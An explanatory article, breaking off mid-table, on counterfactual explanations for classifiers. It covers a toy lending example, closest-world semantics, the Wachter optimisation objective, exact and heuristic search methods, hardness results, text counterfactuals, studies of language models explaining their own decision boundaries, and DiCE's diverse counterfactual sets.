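# Counterfactual explanations for classifiers, and how contrasting cases test which features of a rule matter

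## Classifiers, rules and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how a case would have had to differ for a classifier to put it in another class. For example, a bank might tell a customer who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) used this example in proposing that automated decisions be explained this way to the people they affect. An older way to explain the same refusal is an if-then rule, such as "if income is below £40,000, refuse". The two forms give a person different information, and a well-chosen contrasting case can also show whether a rule is right.

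### A lender with three features

A classifier is a function that assigns each case to one of several classes. Its input is the case's features, meaning the recorded properties that describe it, and its output is the class. Real classifiers may combine hundreds of features through millions of numerical weights, but three yes-or-no features are enough to show how explanations work. Suppose a lender approves any applicant who has a steady income and low debt, and also any applicant who has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower cannot). Write x₁ for a steady income, x₂ for low debt and x₃ for a guarantor, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The classifier is then:

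approve if (x₁ and x₂) or x₃; otherwise refuse.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same function, without the lender, as its running example. The function has only eight possible inputs.

| Case (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Steady income | Low debt | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | no | no | no | refuse |
| (0,0,1) | no | no | yes | approve |
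| (0,1,0) | no | yes | no | refuse |
| (0,1,1) | no | yes | yes | approve |
| (1,0,0) | yes | no | no | refuse |
| (1,0,1) | yes | no | yes | approve |
| (1,1,0) | yes | yes | no | approve |
| (1,1,1) | yes | yes | yes | approve |

The lender refuses an applicant with a steady income, high debt and no guarantor, represented as (1,0,0). This is the original case, the one whose class needs explaining. The cases (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) are contrasting cases for it because each is similar to it but gets the other class.

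The decision boundary separates the cases in one class from those in another. With numerical features it can be a line or a curved surface, and an applicant can fall just short of it. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) gives the example of a Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and would have got his loan at $35,000. With yes-or-no features the boundary runs between neighbouring cases. If the eight cases are the corners of a cube, with an edge joining any two that differ in a single feature, the lender's boundary cuts five of the twelve edges, and two of those five meet at the applicant's corner.

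### Two explanations of one refusal

A rule explanation is an if-then statement, true of the original case, whose conditions someone offers as the reason for its class. Each condition is a term. One rule explanation for the applicant has two terms:

If debt is high and there is no guarantor, then refuse.

This rule is sufficient, which means that every case that satisfies all its terms gets the stated class. Only (0,0,0) and (1,0,0) have x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0, and the lender refuses both.

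Many rules that people use in practice are not sufficient, so researchers grade them by precision and coverage. Precision is the share of the cases satisfying a rule that get the class it predicts. Coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. The rule above has a precision of 2/2, or 100%, and a coverage of 2/8, or 25%. Without the term about debt, it becomes "if there is no guarantor, then refuse". Four cases satisfy this shorter rule, and the lender refuses all of them except (1,1,0), so coverage rises to 50% and precision drops to 75%. Adding the redundant term "income is steady" to the original two terms keeps precision at 100%, but the rule then covers only the applicant, or 12.5% of the cases.

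Coverage and precision were originally measures of human prediction. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defined coverage as how often people think they can predict a model's behaviour, and precision as how accurate those predictions are. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presented a program that finds high-precision rules for any classifier. According to the documentation of Alibi, a software library, the method aims for the largest coverage at a required precision. White and d'Avila Garcez give an example rule for a model that predicts income. If a person has never married and is 28 or younger, the model will predict at most $50,000. The rule has a precision of 97% and a coverage of 15%. About 3% of the people who fit it get the other prediction, which may be why the abstract of *Anchors* puts "sufficient" in quotation marks.

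The figures also depend on how the cases are weighted. Counting each of the lender's eight cases once treats them as equally common, which they would not be among real applicants. If most people who apply without a guarantor had steady incomes and low debts, the rule "if there is no guarantor, then refuse" would have a precision far below 75%. The sufficient rule would stay at 100% under any weighting, because it has no exceptions.

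A counterfactual explanation for the same applicant names a change:

If your debt had been low, the lender would have approved your application.

The change turns (1,0,0) into (1,1,0). The applicant could not have worked out from the rule alone that this would be enough for approval. The rule also holds for (0,0,0), a person without a steady income, whom the lender would still refuse if only their debt were low (0,1,0). Wachter and colleagues describe the same limitation when they compare counterfactuals with a rule from MYCIN, an early medical expert system, in which the stain and shape of a bacterium are strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. They point out that a sample that fails one of the rule's conditions might still be classified as *Neisseria*.

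The counterfactual omits the guarantor, who would have served equally well, and the steady income, without which low debt would not have helped. This lack of generality is White and d'Avila Garcez's main criticism. Mr Jones can learn from a counterfactual what raise would have got him his loan, but not how much each feature contributed to his score or how the features interact. For example, years of employment might count only for people earning under $34,000. White and d'Avila Garcez propose fitting an equation to the classifier's behaviour around the case and presenting it with the counterfactual.

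Even for one applicant, some counterfactual explanations hold for more cases than others. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish two standards. An explanation has weak validity if putting the new values into the original case changes its class. It has strong validity if every case with those values falls outside the old class, whatever its other features. "A guarantor" meets both standards, because the lender approves everyone who has one. "Low debt" meets only the weak standard, because the case (0,1,0) has low debt and is still refused.

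Counterfactuals can leave out features that affect a prediction, which matters a good deal when someone is looking for discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test, then looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. For the two black students, both the test score and race changed. For the three white students, only the test score changed, although the network was the same. A counterfactual that changes race is therefore evidence that the prediction depends on race, but the absence of such a change isn't evidence that race was irrelevant.

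### Closest worlds and contrastive questions

Philosophers studied sentences of the form "if A had been so, B would have been so" long before anyone applied them to classifiers. Because A is usually false, the facts alone don't settle whether such a sentence is true. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, started from a thought experiment suggested by F. P. Ramsey, in which you add A to your beliefs, adjust the others as far as consistency requires, and consider whether B is then true. Stalnaker turned this into a truth condition, under which the sentence is true if B holds in the possible world where A holds and which otherwise differs least from the actual one. David Lewis's 1973 version allows several worlds to tie for closest. In the simplest form of his version, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), B must hold in all the closest worlds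 where A holds.

For a classifier, the possible worlds are the possible inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues measure the distance between two inputs by counting the features on which they differ. Three inputs are at distance one from the applicant's, (1,0,0). The lender approves (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) but refuses (0,0,0). On Lewis's version, "If debt had been low or there had been a guarantor, the lender would have approved" is true, because the lender approves both of the closest inputs that fit the if-clause. "If one of the three features had been different, the lender would have approved" is false, because (0,0,0) also fits the if-clause and is just as close.

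The closest-world account also allows a true counterfactual to become false when a condition is added to its if-clause. In Stalnaker's example, a match would light if struck, but not if it had also been left in water overnight. Similarly, the applicant would have been approved with low debt, but not with low debt and an unsteady income.

A counterfactual explanation reverses this reasoning. A philosopher supposes a change and asks what would have followed, whereas a refused applicant starts with the desired result and asks for the smallest change that would have produced it. The answer depends on how change is measured, and Stalnaker already thought that choosing among orderings of possible worlds was a practical matter that logic could not settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection Kit Fine made in 1975. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there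 would have been a nuclear war, yet a world where a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so judging by overall similarity gives the wrong answer. Lewis replied with a ranking of what counts towards similarity, but critics found counterexamples to that too. A classifier avoids Fine's problem because its inputs fix its output, leaving no later history to compare. Someone must still choose a distance measure, because neither the lender's function nor any other specifies how many pounds of salary equal a year of employment.

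*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of over 250 publications on how people explain things to one another, provides evidence that people want explanations of this kind. Miller concludes that people who ask why P happened want to know why P happened rather than some Q, and calls P the fact and Q the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed. It is a poor answer to why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either. A foil can also shorten the answer. An explanation of why a classifier labels a picture a beetle rather than a spider can mention the six legs and omit the wings and eyes.

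The foil is a different outcome, here approval, while the counterfactual supposes a different cause, here low debt. With two classes the foil is obvious. If the lender could also refer applications to a loan officer, it would have to find out which other outcome the applicant had in mind. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some why-questions, plain ones asked out of curiosity, have no hidden foil. This objection matters little for someone who has just been refused a loan. However, Miller's survey concerns the questions people ask, and does not establish whether an answer computed from a classifier helps them.

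Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in response to a dispute over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that it contains no such legally binding right. They also doubted that an account of a large model's internal workings would mean much to a lay person, and noted that companies have trade secrets to protect. A counterfactual avoids both problems because it describes how the output depends on facts about the person. By their definition, it states that the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and that the model would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed the same. Ideally the values change as little as possible, and a numerical search can find such a change without any account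 of how the model works.

Counterfactual explanations have three proposed purposes: to help a person understand why the system reached a decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what the person could change to get a better result from the current model. One explanation need not serve all three. Telling a loan applicant "If your debt had been low, you would have been approved" may help them understand the refusal. It gives grounds for a challenge only if the recorded debt is wrong or the lender should not have considered it, and it is useful as advice only if the applicant can pay the debt off.

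### What the classifier would output and what would happen

Wachter and colleagues modeled their definition on a statement from the theory of knowledge: "If q were false, S would not believe p." Such a statement describes S's beliefs, which may be wrong. If someone trusts a colleague for being a Capricorn, the trust depends on the star sign even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. The lender's counterfactual is likewise a fact about a function, which outputs approval for the input (1,1,0).

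The counterfactual about the classifier holds the other features constant, but an applicant who sets about reducing the debt may change them too. Suppose the applicant sells the van that the job depends on and uses the money to repay. Debt falls, but the income is no longer steady, and the lender refuses the new application, (0,1,0). The refusal doesn't make the counterfactual false, because selling the van changed the income as well as the debt.

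Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent. They defend this partly by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to lay people. In their diabetes example, someone would have to work out how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another. They also note that counterfactuals can be used to check the data for mistakes without a causal model. If the applicant's debt is low but the lender has entered it as high, correcting the entry changes only that feature, so the classifier's output for (1,1,0) is what the applicant needs to know.

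## How the nearest contrasting case is found

Anyone can find the nearest contrasting case for the lender's applicant by reading down a table of eight rows. Twenty yes-or-no features would need a table of over a million rows, and a feature such as income, which can take any value, makes a complete table impossible. In these cases a program has to search, and it needs a number that measures how good each candidate is.

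### An objective with two parts

Wachter and colleagues proposed this number, which the program tries to make as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The program compares candidates using a sum of two parts. The first is the squared gap between the classifier's score for the candidate, f(x′), and the score wanted, y′, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda). The second is d(x, x′), the distance between the original case x and the candidate x′. A larger λ gives the gap in scores more weight relative to the distance. The program finds the candidate with the smallest sum, then raises λ and searches again until the candidate's score is close enough to y′. Once λ is large, a candidate whose score is far from y′ cannot have the smallest sum, so the program selects the candidate closest to x among those that reach the target score.

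The search resembles training a neural network, except that training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on a fixed set of cases, while the search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the case. Wachter and colleagues report that any optimiser able to train the classifier seems to work about equally well for the search. Papers differ in which term λ multiplies. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, multiply the distance by λ, so in their version a small λ forces the candidate to meet the target.

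The distance adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by a measure of how much that feature varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, is the median distance between people's values for that feature and the feature's median. For example, five people with debts of 10, 20, 25, 30 and 60 (in thousands of pounds) have a median debt of 25. Their debts differ from it by 15, 5, 0, 5 and 35, so the MAD is 5. If the largest debt were 600 instead of 60, the MAD would still be 5, but the standard deviation would be much larger. Dividing the change in each feature by its MAD puts debt in pounds and employment in years on one scale, where a change is large if it is large compared with the usual differences between people.

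The formula fails for a feature that has the same value for most people. If one applicant in ten has a guarantor, the median and the median absolute deviation are both 0, so the program would have to divide by zero. Someone has to choose another scale for such features.

### The distance decides which feature changes

Suppose a second lender uses only income and debt, both in thousands of pounds, and approves any applicant whose score is zero or above:

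score = 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt − 1

An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 30 scores 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the lender refuses. Either 12.5 more income or 10 less debt would bring the score to zero. The deviations determine which of these two cases is nearer.

| Deviation of income | Deviation of debt | Distance if income rises by 12.5 | Distance if debt falls by 10 | Nearest case changes |
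|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.625 | 2 | income |
| 10 | 10 | 1.25 | 1 | debt |

The classifier and the applicant are the same in both rows, but the deviations might come from the customers of two different banks. The applicant would then hear about income from one bank and about debt from the other. A counterfactual that names income is therefore no evidence that income matters more to the classifier than debt does. A wide spread of incomes among customers also doesn't make it easier for this applicant to earn more. The result also depends on how distance is measured. Amgoud and Cooper divide existing methods into those that change as few features as possible and those that keep the total shift small, however many features it involves. If only the number of changed features counted, income and debt would be tied.

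The second row of the table also shows the effect of λ. With a target score of zero, the best candidate lowers the debt by 5 at λ = 4, by 9 at λ = 20, and by 9.9 at λ = 200. At λ = 2 or below, the best candidate is the unchanged applicant, because reducing the gap to the target doesn't outweigh the distance it would add. The debt never falls by the full 10, so the candidate always stays short of approval. Setting the target slightly above the boundary fixes this. With a target of 0.05, the debt has fallen by 10 when λ reaches 20, and the class changes.

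Neither row changes both income and debt, which is typical of a distance that adds up absolute differences. In the first row, changing income by one deviation adds 0.8 to the score, while changing debt by one deviation adds 0.25. Each further deviation adds the same amount to the distance, so closing any part of the gap through debt takes about three times as much distance as closing it through income. The nearest case therefore changes income alone. If the distance squared each change instead, the first small step in any feature would add almost nothing to it, and every feature with some influence would move. The nearest case in the first row would then raise income by 11.4 and lower debt by 0.9. A person can act on that, but two changes are harder to explain than one, and explaining changes to fifty features would be impractical.

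Measuring distance by absolute differences tends to produce explanations that change few features, but does not guarantee it. When Wachter and colleagues applied their distance to a classifier of diabetes risk, two of their three printed examples changed only the insulin level, and the third changed both insulin and glucose.

"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" compares three distance measures on a law school example. For a white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance test score of 18.3, the program used each measure to find the nearest case with an average prediction.

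| Distance | Grade average | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes, no scaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Without scaling, a one-point change in grade average adds as much to the distance as a one-point change in test score, although grades span a far smaller range. The program therefore proposed a grade average that no student could have. Scaling the features fixed this, and measuring distance with absolute differences left the grades unchanged.

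### Gradient descent

Wachter and colleagues searched by gradient descent. The program starts from a random candidate and calculates how a small increase in each feature would affect the objective. It moves all the features a little in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats this until no small step lowers it further. Then it raises λ and continues. The method needs a classifier whose score varies smoothly with the features, as a neural network's does. A decision tree's score stays flat and then jumps, so at most points there is no slope to follow.

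Descent stops at a local minimum that depends on where it started, and a different minimum may give a nearer case. Programs therefore usually start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations. No number of starts guarantees that the program has found the nearest case.

Gradient descent also treats yes-or-no features as continuous, so it can give them impossible values. In the law school data, race was coded 0 or 1, but some candidate counterfactuals had race values of 0.3 or −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed race at 0 in one run and at 1 in another, then kept the nearer result. This is sensible for one feature, but each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of runs.

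The same calculation finds adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image, often too slight to see, that make a classifier mislabel it. By 2017, researchers had already developed efficient methods for finding these perturbations in large networks. Wachter and colleagues point out that most of those methods fool a classifier by making tiny changes to many variables, so they are useless for explaining its decisions.

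Published comparisons of "the Wachter method" can contradict each other because they use different distance functions. *GradCFA* (2026), which introduces a rival gradient method, reports that Wachter's search changed the fewest features of the methods compared. In *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), a search labelled as Wachter's changed nearly all the features. The second study attributes this to gradient descent, which does not limit the number of changes. But it also replaced the original distance with a squared one, which alone would spread the changes across more features.

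### Trial and selection

Many programs use only the classifier's answers. The simplest draws random cases close to the original, then farther away, until one gets another class. Evolutionary methods are more efficient. They start with randomly altered copies of the original, score each on its class and its distance from the original, discard the worst, and combine and alter the rest to create new candidates. After many rounds, most candidates are close to the original and get the desired class. According to Artelt and colleagues, such methods are common for classifiers without usable gradients and are the most popular choice for categorical features.

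The program can check the class of any case it returns, so the user can trust that the class changes. But a nearer case may exist, because the program has not tried every candidate.

A grid makes the trials systematic, but there can be too many to run. If each feature may take ten values, d features give 10^d combinations. Twelve features give a trillion, which would take over thirty years to test at a thousand a second. *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) avoids most of this work with a method called branch and bound. The program sets the features one at a time, trying small changes before large ones, and abandons a partly built candidate as soon as it can't lead to anything useful. In the income-and-debt example, suppose the grid allows income to rise by at most 10. If debt stays unchanged, the best score within reach is −0.1, so the program can skip every candidate on that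 branch.

To decide when to abandon a branch of its search for any classifier, the program has to estimate the best score that branch can still reach. It uses SHAP values, which divide a prediction into a contribution from each feature, and adds up the largest contribution that each feature not yet fixed might make. Because these maximums are estimates, the program could occasionally abandon a branch that contains a better case. It also compares candidates on three distances (the average change, the largest single change and the number of changed features) and keeps every candidate that no other beats on all three. The user doesn't have to choose one distance in advance, but someone still has to choose among the results.

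### Exact search

For some classifiers, a program can find the nearest contrasting case and prove that no other is nearer. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) do this for ensembles of decision trees, which are among the most accurate classifiers for tables of data. Each tree applies a series of tests to a case, such as whether income exceeds 45, until the case reaches a leaf with a score for each class. The ensemble adds the scores from all its trees. The search has four steps.

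1. Collect every threshold that any tree applies to a feature, and cut the feature's range at those points. If the thresholds for income are 45 and 60, there are three intervals. The ensemble treats any two incomes in the same interval identically, so the search loses nothing by doing so too.
2. Create a variable for the interval of each feature and for the leaf that the case reaches in each tree. Require exactly one leaf per tree, and require the leaves to agree with the intervals.
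3. Require the total score of the desired class to beat that of every other class by a small margin.
4. Give each interval a cost, equal to the distance from the original value to the interval's nearest edge. For an income of 50, moving above 60 costs 10 and moving down to 45 costs 5. Ask a solver for the cheapest combination that meets all the requirements.

A solver is a general program that can search for the nearest contrasting case. It rules out whole groups of feature combinations by logic instead of trying each one. When it finishes, no closer contrasting case can exist under the given classifier and distance measure, though that measure may be a poor one.

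Khouna and colleagues compared several ways of stating the problem to a solver on ten datasets. Constraint programming, which can work with the intervals directly, was the best overall. A translation into true-or-false statements did particularly well on forests in which every tree casts a single vote. Integer programming, which translates everything into linear inequalities, was competitive when the model had a moderate number of thresholds and many of its classifications needed explaining, because the inequalities are built only once per model.

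The effort matters because quicker methods can be badly wrong. Khouna and colleagues cite comparisons in which such methods returned cases over ten times as far away as necessary. At ten times the distance, the applicant who needed another £12,500 of income would be told they needed another £125,000. The errors may also vary between applicants, so that one is given nearly the smallest change that would work and another a far larger change than necessary, and neither can tell from the explanation which they got.

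Solvers can also certify a counterfactual that covers more than one case. Ignatiev and colleagues use them to find explanations that specify the feature to change and any features that must stay the same. For the first lender's applicant, one such explanation is that low debt leads to approval if the income stays steady. This applies with or without a guarantor, and the lender approves both cases that fit, (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). In experiments on tree ensembles and neural networks, these explanations generally required changing no more features than those from popular methods that return a single case.

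### Looking up a recorded case

A lender with a file of past applications can look for the nearest one that the classifier approves. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* describes a refinement called NICE. NICE takes the nearest recorded case in the desired class and copies its values into the original case one feature at a time, starting with the most important, until the class changes. This always succeeds, because copying every value would reproduce a case already in the desired class.

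This search isn't guaranteed to find the nearest contrasting case. Suppose the nearest approved application has an income of 70 and a debt of 25. If the program copies income first, the applicant's score rises to 0.3 and the search stops. It has raised income by 20, although 12.5 would have been enough. If the program copies debt first, the score is still −0.25, so it copies income too. The result depends on the order of copying and on which applications are in the file.

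No published ranking settles which of these kinds of search to use. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, argue that earlier comparisons were unreliable because each used its own data splits, classifiers and definitions of success, so a method could appear better because of the set-up. They ran 14 methods on 18 datasets under one procedure. Most of the methods for explaining single cases changed the class every time, so it is more useful to compare them on distance, number of changed features and computing time.

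### Which classifiers make the search hard

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for NP-hard problems, and most researchers believe none exists. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results for counterfactual explanations and for "even if" explanations, which name changes that would have made no difference. An example is "even if your income had been unsteady, the lender would have refused".

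"Even if" explanations have two formal versions. The first is a smallest set of features that fixes the class whatever values the other features take, which amounts to a sufficient rule for the case. The second is the largest change to the case that leaves its class the same.

| Classifier | Counterfactual | "Even if": features that fix the class | "Even if": largest harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
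| Linear score (perceptron) | tractable | tractable | tractable |
| Decision tree | tractable | tractable | not listed |
| Monotonic classifier | tractable | tractable | not listed |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | hard | hard | not listed |
| Neural network (ReLU) | hard | hard | hard |
| Ensemble of trees | hard | hard | not listed |

In a monotonic classifier, improving a feature never worsens the decision, as with both lenders here. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a case the class of the recorded cases most like it. ReLU networks are a standard kind of neural network.

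The search is tractable for a single tree but not for an ensemble. With one tree, a program can measure the distance from the original case to each leaf with the desired class and choose the nearest. With an ensemble, it has to choose a leaf in every tree, and a single case must be able to reach all of them. A hundred trees with twenty leaves each have 20^100 combinations of leaves.

Some of the entries group together problems that differ in difficulty. For neural networks, finding the features that fix the class is thought to be harder than finding a counterfactual, because the program must show that no setting of the remaining features changes the class, whereas a counterfactual requires only one case. The tractable results for monotonic classifiers, and the one for features that fix a decision tree's class, concern finding a set from which no feature can be removed. A program can find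 such a set by trying to drop features one by one. Finding the set with the fewest features may be harder, since it can require comparing a great many of these sets. For nearest-neighbour classifiers with continuous features, the search is tractable if the distance is the ordinary straight-line distance but hard if it is the sum of absolute changes, which gives shorter explanations.

Even approximate answers are hard to compute in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best for small neural networks, ensembles of trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. The same is true of a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the classifier. The factor applies to the whole objective of Wachter and colleagues, which combines the distance from the original input with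 the gap between the classifier's output and the target, so a bad answer may fail to reach the target at all.

These results describe the worst case and mostly concern discrete features. Much less is known about continuous ones. Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers should often settle for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one. Although the general problem is hard, the solvers of Khouna and colleagues find provably nearest cases for many ensembles in practice. A lender that must always give the smallest change would still benefit from choosing a classifier for which that change can be computed.

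### Contrasting texts

To explain why a classifier labels a film review negative, a program has to produce a similar review that the classifier labels positive, and the changed text must still read as English. Words can't be scaled by median absolute deviation as numeric features can, so researchers measure closeness by counting edits or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A language model can write the new text, but the classifier often gives its first attempt the same label as the original.

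*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes a loop called iFlip. A language model rewrites the text to change its class, and the classifier labels the new version. If the class has changed, the program stops. Otherwise, the language model gets its failed attempt back with feedback and tries again, up to a set number of times. The feedback may be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that influenced it most, or a written critique.

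Across three datasets and three language models, iFlip raised the share of texts that changed class by an average of 78.8% relative to three earlier methods, with a loss of about 5% in similarity to the original. Most of the gain seems to come from checking and retrying. The table gives the share of successful rewrites with OLMo2-7B, the smallest of the three models. The inference task is to decide whether a hypothesis sentence follows from a premise sentence, and the program may edit either one.

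| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Inference, editing the premise | Inference, editing the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (an earlier method, FIZLE) | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| Retrying without feedback | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrying with randomly chosen words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Retrying with a written critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

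Feedback that pointed to random words worked about as well as a considered critique. Stopping at the first success helped, because when the program kept revising, it sometimes undid a change of class it had already achieved. Because it stops there, the program doesn't try to shorten a successful edit. An edit it reports as successful is therefore guaranteed to change the class, but may not be the smallest edit that would.

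### Language models explaining their own decisions

When a language model makes the decision itself, a user can ask it what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on three problems small enough to check completely. In one, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned over $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, the researchers could get the model's prediction for all 1,920 combinations and identify the true nearest contrasting case for each. The other two problems concerned house prices and heart disease. The researchers asked each model for a counterfactual to its own prediction, then submitted the altered case in a fresh conversation.

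When the seven models were asked simply for a counterfactual, their answers nearly always changed the class but went much further than necessary. OpenAI's o3 changed the class every time on all three problems, but overshot the nearest case by 16%, 42% and 50% of the greatest possible distance. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time. Only 2.9% of all the models' answers were the nearest case.

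When asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made changes too small to change the class. On the income problem, the average share of changes that changed the class fell from 97% to 36%. The share of answers that matched the nearest case rose to 14.9% across all three problems, and no model exceeded 32% on any problem.

Mayne and colleagues investigated why the models' counterfactuals failed. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so unstable predictions were not the cause. Arithmetic didn't explain the failures either, since o3 always picked the closest of four cases when asked to. In 30 samples of another model's written reasoning, they found no attempt to predict its own answers, and the model often treated the classifier as an outside system. Telling that model to predict its own answers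 raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got better results with text. Ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families classified film reviews and sentence pairs, then edited each text to change their own answer. With a plain request, the smallest Llama model succeeded on 3% of the reviews and the largest on 82%, while the smallest and largest Qwen models succeeded on 17% and 94%. Success rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The edited texts stayed fairly close to the originals, but nobody can list every possible review, so the study could not establish whether a smaller edit would have been enough.

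The two studies are compatible. Swapping "dull" for "gripping" in a review is a small edit that moves the text well past the decision boundary, and a model can produce it with little information about itself. Finding the exact income or age at which its answer changes would require information about where its own boundary lies. When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models list the words behind their decision and then change only those, the edits were usually smaller and more closely matched the evidence that human readers had marked. For the largest Qwen model, however, success on the reviews fell from 94% to 83%.

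All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much more capable. Training may also help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training a model to predict whether a proposed change to a prompt would change its own answer. The paper notes that these predictions have little use in themselves, because anyone with access to the model can run the changed prompt and see.

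## How contrasting cases are shown and what people learn from them

Other contrasting cases are usually worth showing besides the nearest one. For example, either low debt or a guarantor would have been enough for the first lender to approve its applicant. Whoever writes the explanation has to decide how many cases to include and how to present them. Experiments on these choices measure which explanations people prefer, how well they believe they understand the classifier, and how well they can predict what it will do with a new case. An explanation can do well on one of these measures without affecting another.

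### One case or several

A single case is quick to read, but the person may be unable to make the change it shows. Several cases make it more likely that one will be useful, as long as they differ. If the three nearest approved cases have debts of £20,000, £19,900 and £19,800, the last two add nothing to the first.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid such repetition by scoring a whole set of cases at once. Their program, DiCE, looks for k cases, c₁ to cₖ, that make this sum as small as possible:

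(1/k) Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms extend the objective of Wachter and colleagues to a set. One is the average amount by which the cases fall short of the desired class y, and the other is their average distance from the original case x. The loss drops to zero once a case is safely across the boundary, so the program gains nothing by pushing it further. The last term rewards variety. K is a grid with one row and one column for each case in the set, and its entry for cases i and j is

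Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

Each pair of cases has an entry in the grid K, which is 1 if the cases are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The determinant, det(K), reduces the grid to one number. For two cases at distance d, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3. The determinant cannot exceed 1, so the program soon gains more by keeping the cases near the original than by spreading them out. Any set that contains a duplicate has a determinant of 0, however far away the other cases are. Maximising the average distance between cases would not rule out duplicates, because one distant case could raise the average enough to offset them.

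The second lender's applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 30 (in thousands of pounds). In this example, both features have a deviation of 10, and DiCE averages the scaled changes over the features. In one possible pair of cases, the first raises income to 62.5 and the second cuts debt to 20. The pair's determinant is 0.78, and the cases are on average 0.56 from the applicant. Another pair cuts debt to 20 and to 19. These cases are slightly nearer, at 0.53 on average, but their determinant is only 0.09. With the weights that Mothilal and colleagues used (λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1), the first pair scores much better.

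DiCE uses separate steps to keep changes small and to limit how many features change, because the number of changed features is a whole number that gradient descent can't reduce gradually. It first finds its cases, then resets the smaller numerical changes to their original values, one at a time, as long as the case keeps its new class. If the search returned an income of 63 and a debt of 29.5, resetting the debt to 30 would leave a score of 0.02. The case would keep its new class, and the explanation would need to mention only income.

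Mothilal and colleagues tried DiCE on models for income, loans, credit risk and bail. Even when they asked for ten cases, nearly all the results were distinct and had the desired class, while methods without the diversity term often returned duplicates or cases without the desired class. DiCE's cases were farther from the original, since a varied set has to include more distant cases. The table shows one set, for a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. A dash marks an unchanged feature.

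| | Hours a week | Education | Occupation | Employer | Age | Marital status | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (≤ $50,000) | 45 | high school | service | private | 22 | single | female |
| Case 1 (> $50,000) | – | master's | – | – | 65 | married | male |
| Case 2 (> $50,000) | – | doctorate | – | self-employed | 34 | – | – |
| Case 3 (> $50,000) | 33 | – | white-collar | – | 47 | married | – |
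| Case 4 (> $50,000) | 57 | professional school | – | – | – | married | – |

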